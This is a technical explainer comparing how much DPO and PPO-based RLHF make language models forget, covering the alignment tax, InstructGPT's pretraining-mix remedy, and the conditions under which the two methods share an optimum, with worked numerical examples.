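# DPO and PPO-based RLHF: how much each makes a model forget, and how to compare them fairly

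## The two training methods and the forgetting they can cause

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a language model on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. RLHF commonly uses an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and that version is called PPO-based RLHF. Both methods start from a model that can already answer questions, translate and summarise, and both can make it worse at some of these tasks.

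Forgetting usually comes up when people compare the two methods. Suppose a team trains two copies of one model on the same human preferences, one with DPO and one with PPO, and then gives both a reading test. The DPO copy has lost four points and the PPO copy two. The team can't conclude from these numbers alone that PPO forgets less. The PPO copy may have moved less far towards the preferences, or its training may have included something extra that protected the old abilities. The result also depends heavily on which earlier model's score the team used as the baseline.

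### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its general abilities. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example replies to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts for SFT of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

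Preference training usually starts from the SFT model. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, and researchers measure how far the trained model drifts from it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a rule that gives every possible reply a probability. The training data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine replies to a prompt, so one ranking yielded up to 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed a fair share of the pairs.

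To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how they arise, and both methods ordinarily use the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every reply *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of preferring one reply to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

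### The objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, write the goal of RLHF as follows, and they designed DPO to pursue the same goal:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

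Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy. The first term is the average reward of the trained model's replies. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the direction used here, it is the average of the logarithm of π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub> over the trained model's own replies. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A high β keeps the model close to that policy, while a low β lets it move further away to increase reward.

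Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward estimates are accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Preserving old abilities is at best a side effect. The penalty is averaged over the prompts in the training set 𝒟, so if those are chat prompts, the objective has no term for requests to translate a French sentence. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so training on chat can move the model away from its reference on translation even while it stays close on chat.

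### PPO-based RLHF, step by step

PPO-based RLHF pursues this objective by trial and error. The figures below come from InstructGPT.

1. Fit the reward model. This is a separate network, built from a language model by swapping its output layer for one that yields a single number. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen reply and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training at 175 billion was less stable.
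2. Sample replies. The current model answers a batch of 512 prompts. These prompts need no human labels.
3. Score them. The reward model gives each finished reply one number.
4. Subtract the KL penalty. At each token the training program deducts β times the log ratio between the trained model's probability for that token and the reference policy's. InstructGPT used β = 0.02.
5. Estimate advantages. A value model, a further network, predicts from an unfinished reply how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, roughly, how much better the reply turned out than the value model had predicted at that point.
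6. Make the clipped update, then go back to step 2 with the new model.

The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, but only so far. Let ρ be the ratio between the token's probability under the model as it now stands and its probability under the model that wrote the sample. For a token with advantage *A*, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

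With InstructGPT's ε of 0.2, the clip removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability by more than a fifth, or to lower a bad token's by more than a fifth. It limits each step relative to a recent version of the model, but this doesn't safeguard against forgetting, because many small steps can add up to a large change. In the method as described, only the KL penalty compares the model with the reference policy. InstructGPT's runs repeated the loop about 500 times, for 256,000 sampled replies in all.

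Like PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the probabilities of sampled replies according to their advantages, but it has no value model. It samples a group of replies to each prompt and calculates each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

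### DPO

DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained its loss from a closed-form solution of the objective above. What remains is a classification problem on the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

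This is the reward model's loss from step 1, with the separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference policy's probability of the reply. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and the rejected reply down. The push is strongest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and it weakens as the chosen reply's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected reply's. A pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start, when the trained model and the reference policy are identical, and 0.1 once the implied preference for the chosen reply reaches 90%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

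Reaching that 90% requires the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one to grow, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of 9 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5 the factor is 81, and with β = 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion. Such large factors are more plausible than they look, because the probability of a reply is a product over hundreds of tokens. A low β therefore permits more drift in DPO as well, but through a different mechanism, since DPO never estimates the KL divergence or subtracts it from anything. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present through the reference model in the loss.

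In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) classify PPO as reward-based and DPO as reward-free. For a study of forgetting, it matters at least as much where the replies come from. PPO updates the model on-policy, using replies sampled from the model during training. Standard DPO uses offline data, a fixed set of replies collected before training. PPO-based RLHF also uses offline pairs, but only to fit the reward model.

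Authors use these terms differently. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, calls part of its DPO data on-policy because its own SFT model wrote some of the replies. Those replies matched the model when DPO training began, but they stayed the same as the model changed, so they are offline data under the definition used here.

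### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting, also called the alignment tax, is the reference policy's score on abilities outside the preference goal minus the trained model's score on them. A positive value is a loss, and a negative value means that preference training improved those abilities. Alignment gain is the trained model's improvement over the reference policy on the preference goal, as scored by a stated judge.

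DPO improved the chat quality of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model but also caused some forgetting. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, rose from 26.3% after SFT to 49.6% after DPO. The score on DROP, which tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, fell by 3.1 points, from 77.2 to 74.1. The score on PopQA, which tests factual recall, fell by 2.3 points, from 48.6 to 46.3. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose by 4.4 points. The average over all twelve tests rose by 3.6 points, so the forgetting can't be seen from the average alone.

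Forgetting also depends on how far training has gone. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless. They used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples several replies to a prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on it. They measured forgetting against the instruction-tuned model they started from, which matches the definition of the tax above. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell. Testing only an early checkpoint would have missed that later decline.

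One run therefore gives a series of results, each with an alignment gain and an amount of forgetting, and a different β or learning rate gives another series. A method's trade-off curve is the least forgetting it achieves at each level of alignment gain, over all settings tried. Lin and colleagues call this the Pareto front. In the example of the two copies, the four points and two points of forgetting were each measured at a single level of gain, and those levels may be quite different. If the DPO copy gained twice as much as the PPO copy, DPO may have the better curve.

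### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues published the best-known early measurement of the alignment tax. Labellers preferred the replies of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but plain PPO training had made the model worse than GPT-3 at several standard language tasks. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, added a third term to the objective, weighted by a coefficient of 27.8. The model took a step of next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text alongside each PPO update. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled replies, which doubled the training time. The scores below are for the largest models.

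| Test (measure) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A "few-shot" prompt contains worked examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains none. With few-shot prompts, adding the pretraining term recovered all the performance lost on SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) and most of that lost on DROP and translation. It also raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Adding the term hardly changed labellers' preferences.

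Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax relative to GPT-3, the pretrained model, and this choice of baseline greatly affects the result. On zero-shot DROP, the PPO model scores 14.5 points below GPT-3, but the SFT model was already 11.7 points below it. On HellaSwag, plain PPO scores below GPT-3 but above the SFT model. The SFT scores only approximate those of the true reference policy. They appear to come from the SFT baseline, which was trained for 16 epochs on the demonstrations, whereas the PPO runs started from models trained for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in.

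Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3 as the reference model, they raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. On the same model, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored performance on both benchmarks with a small drop in reward. The objective would lead one to expect this, since the KL penalty acts on the training prompts and the pretraining term acts on text of every kind. The low forgetting of PPO-ptx is therefore not evidence that PPO itself causes little forgetting. One could add the same term to the DPO loss, and a comparison that adds it to only one of the two methods would mistake the effect of the term for a difference between the methods.

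### Present recipes

Open recipes of 2025 and 2026 mostly use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. Tülu 3 set the order in late 2024 with SFT, then a length-normalised form of DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer replaces the learned reward model. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for the middle stage for its simplicity and efficiency, instead of pursuing more resource-intensive investigations of PPO. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later model family from the same institute, kept the order and based the last stage on GRPO, with a language model as judge for chat prompts and no KL penalty. Research models from 2026 use similar recipes. *WildTrace* (2026) applies SFT, DPO and GRPO to Olmo 3, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the Tülu 3 sequence, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) stops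 after SFT and DPO. None of these five recipes runs PPO against a reward model fitted to preference pairs. However, all five build on the work of one institute, so they are weak evidence about practice elsewhere, especially in companies that do not publish their recipes.

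## When DPO and reward-model training have the same solution

If DPO and PPO both solved the shared objective exactly, they would produce the same model, with the same amount of forgetting. So when they differ in forgetting, at least one condition of the shared solution has failed. Experimenters control some of these conditions, such as the value of β, but others fail to some degree in nearly every training run.

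### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from a policy that can take any probabilities at all, without the limits of a particular network. For a prompt *x* and a reward *r*, they define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

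This policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The normalising constant *Z*(*x*) makes the results add up to one. Solving the definition for *r* and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

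The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are (1, 0, 2), and β is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by *e*, 1 and *e*² gives 1.359, 0.3 and 1.478, which add up to *Z* = 3.137. Dividing by *Z* gives the optimum, (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). Reply 3 more than doubles its probability. Reply 1 becomes less likely, because a reply gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log *Z*, which is 1.143 here.

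For a real language model nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), since the sum runs over every possible text. PPO gets around this by sampling replies, and DPO by turning the formula round, so that the reward becomes a function of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for any two replies to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

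$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, with the trained model π<sub>θ</sub> in place of π*. In the example, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −0.143, −1.143 and 0.857. Each is 1.143 below the true reward, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

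Writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent exactly one reward function from each set of such equivalent functions, the one for which *Z*(*x*) equals one. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every reply a probability above zero.

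### What the equivalence needs

If a condition fails, the two methods may have different solutions, or they may share a solution that isn't the optimal policy for people's real preferences.

1. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. It rules out cycles, as Song, Swamy and colleagues note in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). Suppose that labellers prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, by 75% to 25% each time, and compare the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, so both methods leave the reference policy as it was. They agree, but the result reflects none of the labellers' preferences.

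2. Both methods need the same reference policy and the same β. With β = 0.5, the optimum in the example moves to (0.248, 0.020, 0.732). Entering the same number in two configuration files doesn't guarantee this condition, because PPO code often rescales the reward. Dividing every score by two has the same effect as doubling β.

3. The policy class must contain the optimum, and the reward class must match the policy class. A class is the set of all policies, or all reward functions, that a given network can represent. If the classes don't match, the two methods can reach different solutions even with perfect data.

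4. The preference pairs must cover the replies that the trained model might give. Otherwise the labels leave the probabilities of some replies undetermined.

5. There must be enough labels. If eight labellers out of ten choose reply 1 over reply 2, the fitted reward difference is log 4, or 1.39, when the true difference is 1. Both methods make this same error, because they fit the same labels. A single label is worse: the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite fit exists, and the outcome depends on the network and on when training stops.

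6. Both sides must optimise exactly. DPO has to reach the minimum of its loss. The other route has two steps, and PPO has to reach the maximum of the objective after the reward model has reached the minimum of its own loss.

A moving reference breaks the second condition even if both runs start from the same model. Xu and colleagues list updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy among the factors behind their best PPO results. The penalty then compares the policy with a more recent model. By the closed form, solving the objective, taking the solution as the new reference policy, and solving again with the same β gives the same policy as a single round with half the β.

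Rafailov and colleagues have evidence that PPO can fail to reach the maximum. They trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. They plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy for 22 runs covering several methods and settings. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that last result. An exact solution would have had the highest possible reward at its level of divergence, so PPO had not found one. The test dates from 2023 and used one small task. It shows that PPO's optimisation can be inexact, but the size of the shortfall will depend on the implementation.

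### Replies that nobody compared

Coverage is the condition with the most serious consequences, which the three-reply example illustrates. Suppose that labellers compare replies 1 and 2 thousands of times, prefer reply 1 in 73.1% of the comparisons, and never see reply 3. The DPO loss then has its minimum, 0.582, at every policy under which reply 1 is 4.53 times as probable as reply 2. The optimum (0.433, 0.096, 0.471) is one such policy, but (0.082, 0.018, 0.9) is another.

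These two policies have the same training loss, but the optimum scores 1.143 on the objective and the second policy scores 0.727. The untrained reference policy scores 0.9, so a run that ended at the second policy would have minimized the training loss and still done worse than no training. It would also have lowered the probability of reply 1, which most labellers chose, from 0.5 to 0.082, a case of likelihood displacement.

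PPO has the same problem. Its reward model learns that reply 1 is worth one unit more than reply 2, but no label constrains its score for reply 3. If it gives replies 2 and 3 the same score, the exact PPO solution is (0.731, 0.161, 0.108), which gives the best reply far too little probability. If it scores reply 3 higher than reply 2 by 4.31 units, the solution is (0.082, 0.018, 0.9), the same bad policy as before. Every probability that DPO could give reply 3 corresponds to some reward for reply 3 under PPO. The difference is that the reward model does the extrapolating in PPO-based RLHF, while the language model itself does it in DPO.

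Extrapolation can also give the right answer, because a network's probabilities for different replies are linked. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that has only two adjustable weights. The three replies have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Any change to the weights shifts the log ratio between replies 1 and 2 by the same amount as the log ratio between replies 2 and 3, so comparisons of the first two replies determine the probability of the third. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, DPO reaches the correct optimum, (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), although no labeller saw reply 3. Both of the compared replies become less probable, as they should in this case. But if the true reward of reply 3 were −1, the same training would give the worst reply a probability of 0.665.

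### The theorem of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues proved a theorem that appears to favour PPO. According to the theorem, PPO's solutions, which are the policies that result from fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and then maximising the objective, are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach every PPO solution and also some that PPO can't.

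The first half of the proof restates that every policy corresponds to a reward function with the same loss, and vice versa. The DPO and reward-model losses therefore have the same minimum, and a policy that maximises the RLHF objective for a best-fitting reward also minimises the DPO loss. This means that if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can end up with the same faulty policy.

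The second half is a counter-example with three replies and a single label, which marks reply 1 as chosen over reply 2.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of replies 1 and 2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (*b*/*a*)<sup>β</sup>). This loss is zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* isn't, so reply 3 can have any probability below 1. PPO can't give reply 3 any probability, because the closed-form solution multiplies by the reply's reference probability, which is zero.

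The argument depends on that zero, but a language model calculates its token probabilities with a softmax, whose output is always above zero, so every possible reply keeps some probability. If a policy minimises the DPO loss and gives every reply a positive probability, its implicit reward is finite for every reply and minimises the reward model's loss, and the same policy is optimal for that reward. PPO can therefore reach the policy too, as long as the reward model can represent that reward. For models without zero probabilities and with matching policy and reward classes, the two sets are equal, so neither is a proper subset of the other.

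Song and colleagues also object that if a preference always goes the same way, the implied reward difference is infinite, which contradicts the usual assumption that rewards are bounded. They also point out that the construction lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount.

The protection can be weak when the reference probability is small rather than zero. If the reference policy gives reply 3 a probability of one in a million, the reward model has to score reply 3 higher than reply 1 by 15.3β for the exact PPO solution to make it nine times as probable. That would be an extreme error with β = 1, but with β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, an error of about 1.5 units is enough.

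In practice PPO would probably not reinforce such a reply, because it can only reinforce replies that it samples, a limit the theorem doesn't include. InstructGPT's training sampled 256,000 replies. Even if all of them had answered this one prompt, a reply with a probability of one in a million would most likely never have been sampled. PPO's inexact optimisation therefore protects the model from an error that exact optimisation would have exploited.

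Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the reference probabilities were above zero. It had eight prompts and eight replies, with small neural networks as the policy and the reward model, and preference pairs that covered only some prompt-reply combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered reply from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered replies, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. This is better evidence about language models than the counter-example, because it doesn't depend on a reference probability of zero. But the result concerns how particular networks extrapolated in one artificial case, and the theorem doesn't predict it.

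### Coverage as a matter of degree

Song and colleagues looked for a difference between DPO and RLHF that doesn't depend on a badly fitted reward. They assume that the reference policy generated the replies in the preference pairs, and that each method's reward is accurate on average over such replies, with a mean squared error of ε. Supervised learning can achieve roughly this accuracy. The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent requires the stronger assumption that the implicit reward is correct for every reply, including those that the reference policy almost never generates.

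The first result concerns global coverage, which holds with a constant *C* if no policy can give any reply more than *C* times its reference probability. A policy can put all its probability on one reply, so *C* must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 5 in the three-reply example. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the objective is at most proportional to *C*√ε. Without global coverage, some policies fit the covered replies just as accurately but have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

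The construction uses three replies, of which the reference policy can give only the first two. If the implicit rewards of those two are too low by the same small amount √ε, their probabilities add up to exp(−√ε/β) instead of one, and the third reply gets the rest. When √ε is 0.05, the third reply gets 5% of the probability with β = 1 and 39% with β = 0.1. A fitting error that looks negligible on the reward scale can therefore shift a large share of the probability to a reply the reference policy cannot give when β is low.

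The second result assumes that the learned reward model's scores stay between −*R* and *R*. The exact solution for that reward model must do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, and its average reward can be at most 2*R* higher. The KL penalty can't exceed that gain, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2*R*/β. RLHF therefore only needs coverage of policies within this distance of the reference policy, a weaker condition that Song and colleagues call local coverage. Its constant is never larger than the one for global coverage and can be much smaller.

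The separation holds, but for language models it is a matter of degree. DPO's infinite failure again requires a reply with a reference probability of zero. Without zeros, global coverage holds, but with a very large constant. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, requires a *C* of about 10<sup>60</sup>. A constant that large makes DPO's guarantee useless, but it doesn't prove that DPO fails. RLHF's guarantee can also become very weak, because even a policy with a modest KL divergence may multiply the probability of a rare reply by an exponentially large factor.

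The RLHF result depends on the scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without the bound, RLHF fails on the same example. They defend the assumption by noting that clipping and normalising rewards is standard practice, while DPO's log ratios have no natural limit of this sort. This fairly describes how people train models, but it means that much of the difference comes from a limit on the reward that an experimenter can set or omit. The resulting bound is also loose when β is low. With scores between −1 and 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it allows a KL divergence of 100.

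To test whether the missing penalty matters, Song and colleagues added it to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on replies sampled from the model being trained. It needs no reward model. They first tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with three random seeds and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

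| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO drifted less and won more often than DPO, so at least some of DPO's drift did not help with the preference goal. When training ran for five passes over the data instead of one, divergence also grew less with HyPO than with DPO.

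Less drift does not necessarily mean much less forgetting. In a second test, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 74.9 to 73.6 with DPO and to 73.8 with HyPO. MMLU scores barely changed under either method. HyPO had the larger alignment gain for about the same forgetting, since the 0.2-point gap on GSM8K is too small to mean much.

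### Mismatched policy and reward classes

In PPO-based RLHF, the policy and the reward model may differ in what they can represent. They probably did in InstructGPT, whose largest policy was far bigger than its reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses how such mismatches make the two methods perform differently. The three-reply example shows that which method does better depends on whether the policy class or the reward-model class is too narrow.

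Suppose first that the reward model can't distinguish reply 1 from reply 3, so it has to give both the same score. Labellers compare all three pairs equally often, and labels are plentiful. The fitted score for replies 1 and 3 is 1.42 above that of reply 2, between their true leads of 1 for reply 1 and 2 for reply 3. The exact PPO solution is then (0.647, 0.094, 0.259). DPO has no separate reward model, so with an unrestricted policy it still reaches the optimum, (0.433, 0.096, 0.471).

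Now suppose the reward model is perfect but the policy is restricted, so that training can't change the ratio of reply 1 to reply 3 from its original 5 to 2. DPO's implicit reward is then the same for these two replies, and DPO ends at (0.647, 0.094, 0.259). PPO ends at (0.639, 0.106, 0.255), the best policy the restriction allows. The results differ because DPO averages over replies 1 and 3 according to how often labellers compared each with reply 2, whereas PPO averages over them according to how often the policy gives each one.

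If the same restriction applies to both the policy and the reward model, PPO also ends at (0.647, 0.094, 0.259), so the two methods agree again. The methods therefore agree whenever the policy and reward classes match, even when neither class contains the truth.

The choice of prompts also matters when the policy class is narrow, because a restricted policy has to trade off performance on some prompts against others, while an unrestricted policy can be optimal on every prompt separately. PPO may train on many prompts that have no preference pairs. A comparison that gives PPO these extra prompts changes both the training prompts and the algorithm.

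### When the reference policy favours the rejected reply

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs one more condition. Let δ be the log of the chosen reply's probability divided by the rejected reply's, under a given policy. A negative δ means that the policy gives the rejected reply more often. If Δ*r* is the true reward difference between the two replies, the closed form gives

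$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

When the reference policy strongly favours the rejected reply, δ* can be negative even though people prefer the chosen one. Yang and colleagues' main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data. When it isn't, they argue, RLHF still converges to δ* while DPO keeps increasing δ.

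One can check this with numbers. Let δ<sub>ref</sub> be −3, so that the rejected reply starts out 20 times as probable as the chosen one. With Δ*r* = 1 and β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum is −3 + 2 = −1, which violates the proposed condition. For DPO, the Bradley–Terry model implies that labellers choose the better reply 73.1% of the time and the other one 26.9% of the time. The expected DPO loss, as a function of δ, is

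$$-0.731\log\sigma\big(0.5(\delta+3)\big)-0.269\log\sigma\big(-0.5(\delta+3)\big)$$

The DPO loss is 0.693 at the starting point, δ = −3. It falls to its minimum of 0.582 at δ = −1, which is also RLHF's optimum, then rises to 0.605 at 0 and 0.665 at 1. Once δ passes −1, the pairs labeled the other way pull it back.

Yang and colleagues reach a different result because they treat the labels differently in the two halves of their proof. They use Bradley–Terry probabilities to derive the equivalence. To derive the failure, they consider only the label in which the better reply wins, and note that a higher δ would reduce the loss on that label. This reduction occurs for every pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition, so if this step were valid, DPO and RLHF would never be equivalent and the first half of the theorem would be false. In the same appendix, they concede that the substitution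 behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ*, and later give a formula for DPO's optimum that is identical to the one for RLHF.

When every label on a pair favours the same reply (hard labels), DPO pushes δ up without limit. A reward model fitted to those labels has no finite optimum either, so PPO's target keeps moving in the same direction. This overfitting can make the two methods differ in practice, and it doesn't depend on whether the reference policy favours the rejected reply.

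Under this condition, the optimum that DPO and RLHF share therefore still ranks the two replies wrongly. Yang and colleagues come close to accepting this in a later appendix, where they write that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected reply in the same situation and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. In their view, the remaining difference is that RLHF is more transparent, because one can diagnose the problem and adjust β or improve the reward model, whereas the problem does not show in DPO's loss curve. But lowering β helps DPO in the same way. In the example, both methods rank the replies correctly once β is below one third, and both arrive at δ = 1 when β = 0.25. The problem is not hard to detect in DPO either, since every training step already calculates the probabilities of both replies.

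Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The term Δ*r*/β averaged 0.20, which implies a mean reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would be almost evenly split on a pair with that difference. The scores are therefore probably on too small a scale to serve as Bradley–Terry rewards, and the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs in which the reference policy gives the rejected reply the higher probability. This often happens simply because the rejected reply is shorter, since a longer reply is usually far less probable, however good it is.

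Their experiments do show that a poor reference policy hurts DPO. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected replies from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used each resulting model as a reference policy. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. They didn't train PPO from these reference policies, so the results don't show whether PPO would have done better than DPO.

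CPO also has a different target from the other two methods. Its margin pushes δ past the point where reward and KL penalty balance, to put the chosen reply ahead. In the example, this moves δ from −3 to above zero, while the shared optimum is −1. Ranking such pairs correctly requires more drift from the reference policy, whether through CPO's margin or a lower β in DPO or PPO, and the extra drift may weaken other abilities.

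## Why DPO and PPO produce different models in practice

No real training run meets all the conditions under which DPO and PPO reach the same solution, so the finished model depends on the individual updates during training, which differ between the two methods.

### One DPO update

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p_w}{p_l}\Big]$$

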